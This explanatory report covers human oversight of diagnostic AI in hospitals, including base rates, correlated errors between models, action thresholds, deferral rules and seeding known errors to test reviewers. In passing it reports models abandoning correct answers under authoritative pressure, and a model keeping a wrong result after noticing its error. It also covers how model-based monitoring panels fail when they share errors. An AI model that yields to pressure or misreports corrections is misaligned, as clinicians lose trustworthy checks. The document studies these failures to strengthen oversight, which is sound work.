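An AI trained on data from an outbreak may continue to overdiagnose the disease after the outbreak ends. Von Felten and colleagues tested how such a tool affects its users' diagnoses. They asked 46 people in Britain, most with little medical knowledge, to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe. Each person assessed 60 patients with each of two AI tools, giving an answer before and after seeing the tool's advice. One tool was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue.

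Participants gave some weight to base rates before seeing any advice. They chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold, although colds are much more common. The balanced tool's advice then reduced the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while the skewed tool's advice raised those odds by more than half.

With the skewed tool, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, as if they had learned its mistake, while with the balanced tool they became less likely to. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer therefore does not fully protect an overseer from this, because the AI's earlier answers can still affect that judgment.

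Participants partly noticed that something was wrong with the skewed tool, but they still absorbed some of its bias. When they were wrong and the skewed tool was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool.

Half of each tool's advice in the experiment was wrong, which exaggerated the problem. The imaginary patients also came from data in which the three diseases were equally common, so the stated base rates didn't match the cases. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to compare how often an AI suggests each diagnosis with how often the hospital's patients have it.

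### Using counts and a separate calculator

The 1,000-patient table uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people such as "18 of 116", instead of percentages. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that people solve base-rate problems better with counts. This is partly because counts already include the base rate, so they require fewer steps. Von Felten and colleagues point out that people still have to do some arithmetic, and recommend icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected people coloured in. Earlier research found that icon arrays reduce base-rate neglect in medical decisions.

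That evidence comes from people solving problems about tests and risks, and it does not show that counts help a physician catch an AI's mistakes. But counts are easy to add. The software could use the hospital's own figures to display "Of 116 patients flagged like this one, about 18 have a clot" next to its warning.

A more ambitious design calculates the probabilities entirely outside the language model. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to talk to the patient and turn each reply into a finding. Each finding is weighted by how sure the patient sounds, so "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a plain yes. A separate program stores a table of how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs with it. After each reply, this program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the question likely to be most informative. It gives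 a diagnosis if one becomes probable enough, and otherwise leaves the case undecided.

A hospital can inspect this table and replace the base rates with its own without retraining the language model. It can also see where the base rate enters the calculation, which makes double counting easier to avoid. In tests with simulated patients, Kesmen and colleagues found that the system diagnosed better than leading language models working alone, even when it used a smaller model for the conversation. For some tests, the table came from records in the same dataset as the test patients, an advantage a hospital could not count on. But the system also did better when a language model supplied all the table's figures, so better information does not explain the whole result.

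The separate program also has weaknesses. It can only assess diseases in its table, so the physician still needs an entry for "none of these". It also counts related findings, such as a swollen leg and a sore calf, as if they were independent evidence. Real patients may give less tidy answers than simulated ones.

### Rare diseases and unfair comparisons

Someone who relies too heavily on base rates will miss rare diseases. In the hospital where 2% of patients have an embolism, an AI that never diagnosed one would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 20 patients who needed treatment.

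Language models are worse at diagnosing rare diseases than common ones. In tests reported in *MeDxAgent* (2026), a baseline system correctly diagnosed 56% of common diseases and 37% of rare ones. Dividing the consultation among several AI agents raised accuracy on rare diseases to 49%. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested five open models on real hospital notes. The patients usually had at least one sign of the rare disease, but the models ranked other conditions above it, so missing information did not explain most of the failures.

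Ranking a rare disease low is sometimes correct, because one of its signs may be more common in people who have something else. The physician should therefore use the base rate to judge how likely a disease is, but not to decide whether it belongs on the list. A dangerous disease with a 2% probability can be worth testing for, even though a harmless one with a 30% probability may not be.

Using base rates can also be unfair to a person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* describes a woman at a club who mistook a man named Franklin for an attendant because of his race. A reference class based on his clothes would have been both fairer and more accurate, since clothes could distinguish a uniformed attendant from a guest in evening dress.

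*To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) notes that most medical risk calculations leave out demographic information other than age and sex, and that this can make predictions worse and more unequal. Leaving group membership out of a risk score does not guarantee equal treatment, because the same score can correspond to different probabilities in different groups, as *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out. For example, a suspect rated "high risk" might belong both to a group for which the rating is accurate and to another for which it is too high.

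An organisation should not leave these judgments to the AI. In Vitali and Banaji's study, the models first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of an aircraft. They then rated the statement of a person who had used base rates to conclude that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. On a scale from 1 to 7 for qualities such as fairness and accuracy, GPT-4o typically gave the statement 2 and Claude gave it 1. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models had claimed in the other experiment, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the statement is wrong, which weakens Vitali and Banaji's charge of hypocrisy.

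It also matters what a base rate is used for. If it leads a physician to order a scan, the scan can show that the patient is an exception. But no test can show that a suspect will not reoffend, so a base rate may settle his case before he can respond to it. A police force could require evidence about the suspect himself before using a risk rating against him, and could tell him which group the rating compares him with.

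### Steps for the overseer

No trial has tested the following steps together. A busy physician could not do the arithmetic by hand for every patient, so the hospital's software should store the base rates and do the calculations.

1. Before she sees the AI's answer, the physician chooses the reference class. The software shows how many patients per 1,000 in that class have each dangerous condition on her list.
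2. If two classes fit and the hospital has too few records of their overlap, she keeps both figures.
3. She crosses out any finding that she has already used to choose the class.
4. She checks what kind of answer the AI has given. If it is a flag whose sensitivity and specificity the hospital has measured, the software shows the true and false alarms per 1,000 patients. If it is a probability from a model with a known training base rate, the software replaces that rate with the local one. If it is an unexplained probability from a language model, she uses the findings it cites and ignores the number.
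5. She keeps every dangerous condition on the list, however rare, and compares its probability with the level at which the hospital has decided to act.
6. When new results arrive, the software starts again from the base rate and all the evidence, without the AI's earlier estimate.

In the chest-pain case, the AI diagnosed pneumonia and did not flag a possible embolism. Suppose again that 10% of patients with recent surgery have an embolism. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the AI would leave 820 of every 1,000 such patients unflagged, and 10 of those 820 (about 1.2%) would have an embolism. But this AI tends to overlook surgery, so it may miss a larger share of embolisms in this group than in others. If its sensitivity here were only 60%, 40 of 850 unflagged patients (4.7%) would have an embolism. The hospital should therefore measure the AI's sensitivity separately for patients with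 recent surgery before clinicians treat a missing flag as reassuring.

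## Adding independent checks and setting thresholds for action

A hospital's AI will miss some clots, however carefully the hospital measures its performance. The hospital can still arrange the work so that a missing flag alone does not send a patient home with a clot. The principle is to assume that every person and machine involved will sometimes be wrong, and ensure that no single mistake can cause harm by itself.

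To apply it, the hospital assumes that each step of the decision has failed, one at a time, and looks for something else that would protect the patient.

| Mistake | What could still prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| The AI overlooks the knee operation | The hospital's rule for chest pain puts a clot on the list anyway |
| The physician settles on pneumonia too early | Her written plan commits her to a scan if a leg is swollen |
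| The laboratory files another patient's normal clot test under the woman's name | Nothing, unless someone checks the label or repeats the test |
| The radiologist overlooks the clot on the scan | A second radiologist reads it |

This design would not catch a misfiled test, because the AI, the physician and any colleague who reads the record would all rely on the same false result. The hospital needs another safeguard against misfiled tests more than a third opinion on the diagnosis.

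### How much a second check adds

Suppose the AI makes 100 serious errors, and two checks each miss 20 of them. If the misses are unrelated, the second check misses 20% of the 20 errors the first missed, so only 4 get past both. But both checks often miss errors in the same difficult cases. When two judges make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated.

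The correlation between two sets of misses, written φ (phi), is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each check misses a share *p* of the errors, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
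| 1 | 20 |

If the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.5, the second check misses 12 of the 20 errors that got past the first. Its miss rate is 20% across all errors but 60% for these, which matter most to the patient.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks with different miss rates both miss an error: *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and φ is the correlation between misses. The formula implies that making checks more accurate can reduce shared misses more than making them more independent. If each check misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both checks miss the same 12% of errors. Halving the miss rates would reduce this to 5.5%, while halving the correlation would reduce it to 8%.

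All these figures assume that a flag from either check is enough to stop the decision. If both checks have to flag it, the pair misses 28% of errors at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse than using one check. However, letting either check stop the decision can cause more false alarms than using one check. If each wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, together they would flag between 10% and 19%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

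### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, long before language models existed, some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them side by side and taking the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

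Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs, about a tenth as many.

The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so having separate teachers did not prevent them.

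The programmers were students and the programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other software. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Still, the experiment shows that working separately does not guarantee independent errors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can prove that they are independent. Likewise, a hospital might multiply three small miss rates and conclude that one clot in 100,000 will get through, but it could never observe enough patients to confirm this.

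### Language models share mistakes too

A hospital that uses AI systems from competing companies may find that they fail on the same patients. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

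Adding more models therefore helps much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

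For nine votes, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On the legal questions, a vote among 15 models did worse than the best of them (84.3% against 90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Even correlations between pairs can understate how often an entire panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. That is a small number of problems, and a few could have had faulty answer keys, but voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. A hospital with three checks should count how often all three fail together instead of estimating it from pairs.

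Choosing models from different families offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

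### Ranking checks by their independence

A check is more independent if it shares less with the answer it checks. The table ranks five kinds of check from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the AI's answer | What it might find in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its answer | Training, the record and the first answer | A misquoted test result |
| Another model | Similar training and the record | The operation, if only the first model overlooked it |
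| Another person | The record | A clue that models tend to overlook |
| A different source of data | Only the patient | A swollen leg that nobody had recorded |
| A physical test | Only the patient | The clot itself |

The evidence for the top of the ranking is fairly good. When models estimated rough quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors were correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula for votes, 30 answers from one model would be worth about 1.1 independent estimates. The study used small models and numerical questions, so the figures for diagnosis could be quite different.

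Rereading a model's written reasoning may also fail to reveal an error, because the reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. Pressing the model harder can backfire. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) found that criticism in an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5, an older model, abandon more of its correct answers without improving its overall accuracy.

Changing how a model checks an argument may help more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that examines an argument one step at a time with two AI judges that assess each solution as a whole. At least one of the three erred on each of 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. This is encouraging, though 15 problems are too few to show how often such methods would fail together in medicine.

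One easy check is to ask an AI about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions. If it answers yes when asked whether a clot is more likely than pneumonia, and yes again when asked the reverse, the hospital can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct diagnosis. When Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs on the models' written verdicts, the contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The check missed the rest because both models were consistently wrong. For example, it would not catch an AI that wrongly favored pneumonia in both sessions.

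People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older language models on 2,133 written cases. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. But when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis among its top five, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Kohli also estimated that ten people were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were. That comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most people gave.

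People and AI still fail on some of the same cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, two groups of physicians and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 all misdiagnosed 4 of the 40 cases.

The case for the bottom two rows rests more on reasoning than on experiments. The patient can mention an operation that is missing from the record, and a CT scan does not depend on what anyone has written or remembered. But someone has to suspect a clot before ordering the right scan, and if the request form lists only pneumonia, the radiologist could concentrate on the lungs and overlook the arteries.

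Inputs also need checking, because a single false one, such as the misfiled clot test, can make several checks fail at once. Before anyone relies on a result that would rule out a clot, the software can compare the name, date of birth and time on the sample with the patient's details. If the result conflicts with her condition, repeating the test is more useful than asking a second AI to interpret it.

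### A traffic light built from three models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether a panel of models can help physicians notice wrong advice. The 72 physicians, who had AI training, received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

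Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the color of the light, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians given the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Few other randomised trials have shown that a simple addition to the screen helped physicians who were receiving some wrong advice. The true gain could be quite small, though, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The score also covers all six cases, so it doesn't measure how many of the planted errors the physicians caught.

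The light probably worked better in the trial than it would on a ward. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three models had a good chance of recognising them as odd. On a ward, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, but GPT-5.1 also supplied one of the three ratings, and the other two models might make the same errors.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and it recommends treating the woman for pneumonia. If one model accounts for the operation and rates the recommendation at 20% while the other two rate it at 95%, the average is 70% and the light turns red. If all three miss the operation, the light turns orange when they rate the recommendation at 95% and green when they rate it at 100%. So the signal is most reassuring when every model makes the same error, which is when the physician most needs a warning.

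A hospital could still use a red light as a reason to look more closely, but it should not let a green light cancel any other check, such as the rule that keeps a clot on the list. It could also show the three ratings separately, because an average can hide one low rating. If the model that noticed the operation had given 60%, the average would have been 83% and the light would have been orange.

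### The probability at which to act

Even with a reliable probability, the physician needs an action threshold, the probability above which the hospital has decided to order a scan. This threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, which here means an unnecessary scan with its radiation and delay. Let *M* be the harm of a missed clot, and *p* the probability that the patient has one. If the physician scans, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the scan is unnecessary only if there is no clot. If she doesn't, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Scanning is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

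*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed clot is 20 times worse than an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| How many times worse a miss is | Scan above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% |

In the hospital where 2% of emergency patients had an embolism, a flagged patient had a 15.5% chance of one. A flagged patient with chest pain should therefore get a scan there, even though the flag is probably a false alarm. Scanning all 116 flagged patients would mean 98 unnecessary scans, while scanning none would mean 18 missed embolisms, which would be as harmful as 360 unnecessary scans. The physicians don't have to agree on the exact ratio, because scanning is better as long as a missed embolism is more than about five and a half times as harmful as an unnecessary scan.

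The woman with pneumonia symptoms is a harder case, because the AI did not flag her. If the AI's sensitivity in patients with recent surgery is only 60%, she has a 4.7% chance of a clot before anyone examines her further. That is almost exactly the threshold, where scanning and not scanning are about equally harmful on average. Examining her leg is then well worth the time, since the finding could easily move her probability above or below the threshold.

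How much worse one error is than another is a value judgment, and an AI should not make it alone. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. If the doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, the threshold is a 10% risk of such a cancer, and a missed cancer counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The patient's preferences can also set the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk was at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

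Thresholds can reasonably differ between patients. The contrast dye used in a scan may do more harm to someone with poor kidney function, which raises her threshold. Vickers and colleagues also point out that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold, because finding the disease then does more good. The hospital should set a standard threshold in advance and let physicians depart from it if they record why. Otherwise, someone who already favours a diagnosis of pneumonia could choose a threshold that avoids the scan.

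The rule also needs realistic probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine a model whose estimates are all ten times too low. It would still rank patients correctly, but it would put a man's 40% risk at 4%, and he would not get the biopsy he needed. The hospital should therefore apply the rule to rates it has measured in its own patients, not to a language model's stated confidence.

### Showing less of the AI's prediction

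Once a hospital has a threshold, its software can show the physician only whether the patient's score is above or below it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied this idea with 150 loan specialists, who approved or refused real past applications. Some specialists saw no AI prediction, some saw the AI's score, and others saw only whether it was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

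Specialists earned the same bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly refusing one, so the two mistakes were equally costly. The threshold formula then gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and this cut-off worked best. Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI help. Specialists who saw it also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the score.

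Showing specialists only whether a score is above the threshold, instead of the score itself, can help them choose better because people often misjudge what a score implies. A specialist who sees a 55% chance of repayment might refuse the loan out of caution, even though approving it is the better choice.

However, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. A physician at the bedside may have some, such as a swollen leg she has just found, and her next step should then depend on whether the AI had put the risk at 4.7% or 0.1%. She would see the same "below the threshold" signal in both cases. A simple signal therefore suits a reviewer who sees only the AI's data, but a physician at the bedside should also be able to see the AI's risk estimate.

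The cut-off must also reflect the harm a mistake would cause. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues instead compared the models' confidence with ChatGPT's average accuracy. If the models are 95% confident in pneumonia and the remaining 5% is the chance of a clot, the light is orange, even though a 5% risk of a clot is already above the threshold for a scan.

### Handing over, declining to answer and stopping

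Under a deferral rule, the AI passes a case to a person, or a person passes it to a more expert one, instead of deciding it. Disagreement between models is a useful trigger for deferral. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disagreement to a person would have put about 251 of the panel's 280 errors under review, but it would have missed the other 29, where all nine models agreed on the wrong answer.

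The person would also have had to judge 68% of the items. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous ones, so a hospital might have fewer disagreements. The hospital could reduce the work further by deferring to a person only when a panel member suspects a dangerous condition. Similarly, in *Theoria*, accepting an answer only when the step-by-step method and one of the other judges agreed raised precision to 95% or 96% but left more than half of the problems undecided.

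A deferred case should go to someone who can gather new evidence. Software that only chooses between existing answers, whether from a person and an AI or from several models, has improved results little. Deferral also fails if the expert is asleep or has 30 other cases, so the rule should specify who takes the case and how soon.

Abstention means the AI gives no answer. The tests with the right answer removed showed that models rarely abstain when they should, so the software should enforce it. It could withhold a diagnosis whenever a result needed to exclude a dangerous condition is missing. A blank screen would not help the physician much, but the protocol by Chang and Geng uses an "informed refusal", which lists the answers still in dispute, the missing evidence and a question that would settle the matter. For the woman with chest pain, it might read "pneumonia or a clot; no scan of the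 lung arteries; are they clear?"

A stop condition goes further and halts the normal process, for example when a test result has the wrong date of birth, or when someone tries to discharge a patient who is above the threshold for a scan but hasn't had one. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) includes such a rule in a five-layer protocol for important decisions. The person flags the AI when it starts to flatter or agree automatically, and the session ends if this continues after three flags.

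Jadad's protocol has not been tested in a controlled study. He developed it using three imaginary business ventures, judged the results himself and was the only human participant. Chang and Geng ran experiments, but they measured how models responded to an audit, not whether people made better decisions. Neither protocol has enough evidence behind it for a hospital to adopt it.

Stop conditions have a longer history in engineering, where designers paired them with a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the computers controlling the wing flaps disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could fly and land safely without them. An emergency department cannot stop treating patients while it investigates a disagreement. Its fallback is a physician who can make the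 diagnosis without the AI, and she needs regular practice to do that well on a busy night.

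## Testing and maintaining oversight once the system is in use

A hospital that has installed all these checks still does not know how many of the AI's mistakes its physicians miss. It can count the mistakes they catch, but a missed clot may be discovered weeks later in another hospital, or never. Asking the physicians is not a reliable way to find out, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice that their AI was getting worse. To estimate how many mistakes physicians miss, the hospital needs some errors whose number and position it already knows.

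### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to measure whether overseers catch it. Suppose a hospital plants errors in 50 of the AI reports that its radiologists check, and they catch 40. Their catch rate is 80%, but 50 errors are a small sample. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, so the radiologists could be missing between one error in nine and one in three. If they caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

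The formula treats every error as an independent test. If a few radiologists saw most of the errors, or if 30 of the 50 were the same kind of mistake, the uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

A radiologist who rejected every report would catch all 50 errors. The hospital should therefore also include reports it has confirmed are correct, and count how many the radiologists reject. Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 reports. Radiologists who catch 80% of its errors and reject 5% of its correct reports would stop 40 wrong reports and about 48 correct ones. If they rejected 20% of the correct reports, they would stop 190 of them.

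Seeding errors must not put a patient at risk. The safest cases to use are closed ones with a confirmed diagnosis, which the hospital can mix into the radiologist's queue. The software should block any order she places for such a case and reveal the seeded error as soon as she has decided. Staff should know that the hospital seeds errors, but not when.

This test works for someone who reads images from a queue. An emergency physician would recognise it at once because there would be no patient to examine, so the hospital would have to test her in simulated shifts. Changing the AI's answer about a real patient, even for a minute, would be too dangerous because the false answer could still influence her after it was corrected.

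### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeding. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture, so that the test does not let a real bag through unchecked. The EDPS paper recommends the technique as a model for keeping overseers of automated systems alert.

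*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis. It covers about 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. A screener had to see about 100 false threats for a score with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. For scores that affect someone's job, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which would take about 170 and 390 false threats respectively by the paper's formula.

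A radiologist who checks 50 reports a day would meet one seeded error a day, so 390 would take her well over a year. A hospital can therefore measure a whole department within weeks, but it should be slow to judge an individual. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling data and using a large library of representative threats. The seeded errors must also be hard enough to catch. Buser and colleagues' figure of 100 applies only when screeners catch fewer than 90% of the false threats, because good screeners can't be distinguished from average ones on a test that nearly everyone passes.

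Screeners' scores also predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that false threats measure a real skill. However, an earlier study that Buser and colleagues review found a modest link in one dataset and none in another.

Seeded errors have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 projected threats. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners found these more easily. The effect was small, since removing the badly aligned images would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

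Invented diagnostic errors could be much easier to spot than an AI's own, which tend to look plausible. A hospital could instead test its oversight with real mistakes its AI has made. But it knows only about the mistakes that someone discovered, which are probably easier to spot than average, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

Seeding is also meant to keep people attentive. False threats make targets more common, which counters the tendency to miss rare ones, and they give screeners regular feedback. Attention also fades with time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

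Physicians who check an AI's reasoning may tire at a different rate, so a hospital should compare the share of errors they catch early and late in a shift. It should also keep planting errors, because if it stops after a month, errors become rarer again and physicians may catch a smaller share of them than they did that month.

### Pairing each flawed case with a sound one

The hospital can test the AI in a similar way, especially after an update. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets out a protocol. The tester takes a case whose answer she has verified, makes a copy with one fact changed, and gives each version to the AI in a separate conversation. In each conversation, she first asks the AI to evaluate the case, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally asks for a line-by-line check.

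Lavinda tested ChatGPT on the results of a student chemistry experiment and five flawed versions of them. The AI found three of the five errors at the first request and all five after the second. One error it missed at first listed 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. The AI rebuilt the calculation around the impossible amount and reported a believable yield of 51.2%. When challenged, it spotted the unit error but still gave 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Testers should therefore score noticing an error separately from correcting it.

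Testing the sound version of a case matters just as much as testing the flawed one. When Lavinda challenged the AI about correct results, the AI kept the right yield but raised some unfounded doubts. A tester who used only flawed cases would have seen the benefit of the challenge but missed these doubts.

The numbers themselves are weak evidence about any AI. Lavinda ran each case once, could not identify the model behind the free website, and scored the answers herself while knowing which cases were flawed. The second request also combined pressure from an authority with a chance to look again, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

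The pairing is still useful. A hospital could take the record of a past patient with a clot and make a copy that omits her recent knee operation. If the AI gave the same probability of a clot for both versions over repeated runs, the hospital would know that the AI was ignoring the operation.

### Watching many cases at once

Seeded errors and paired cases reveal only the kinds of mistake someone thought to test for. To find others, Gaube and colleagues recommend a layer of oversight to monitor totals over days or weeks. Four measures are fairly easy to collect, but all can mislead.

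| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers who accept everything, or an AI that is getting worse | A very accurate AI also produces few overrides |
| Time per review | Fading attention | Easy cases and growing experience also shorten reviews |
| Case mix | Patients unlike those in the AI's tests | A new way of recording diagnoses can look like a change in patients |
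| Outcomes by subgroup | A fault that affects one group | Small groups vary by chance, and missed diagnoses often go unrecorded |

The override rate is easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This low override rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that the officers accepted them without thinking.

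Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. The first overrides 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The second chooses which answers to override at random, so she overrides two or three wrong ones and about 47 right ones. Both agree with the AI 95% of the time, but seeded errors would reveal the difference, because the first reviewer would catch about 80% of them and the second about 5%.

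Staff may also have been told not to override. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS paper describes local managers who discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Override rates would not reveal this pressure, so someone has to ask the staff.

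*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests two warning signs in review times: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they do not get longer as the work becomes more complex. The second is probably more informative, since an experienced reviewer may speed up on easy cases but should still slow down for hard ones. The paper also cautions that employers could use such data to rate their staff, and that people change their behaviour to suit a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that the hospital records review times can leave a report open while doing something else.

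Changes in the mix of cases can alter the other measures even if the AI and the reviewers stay the same. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 31% of the AI's flags were false where embolisms were common and 84% where they were rare. If embolisms became similarly rare at the first hospital, its physicians should override more flags. A manager who saw only the rising override rate might conclude that the AI had deteriorated.

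Outcomes by subgroup are the measure most likely to expose unfair treatment, but subgroups are often very small. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a hiring tool whose maker promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Checking many subgroups also raises the chance of false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong.

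Finding missed diagnoses takes a deliberate search, because most patients the AI doesn't flag are never scanned. If 1.2% of unflagged patients had a clot, a thorough follow-up of 100 of them would find no clots about 30% of the time. The EDPS paper recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high, which here would mean patients who recently had surgery. It also notes that sampling finds an error only after the decision has taken effect.

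### Workload and loss of skill

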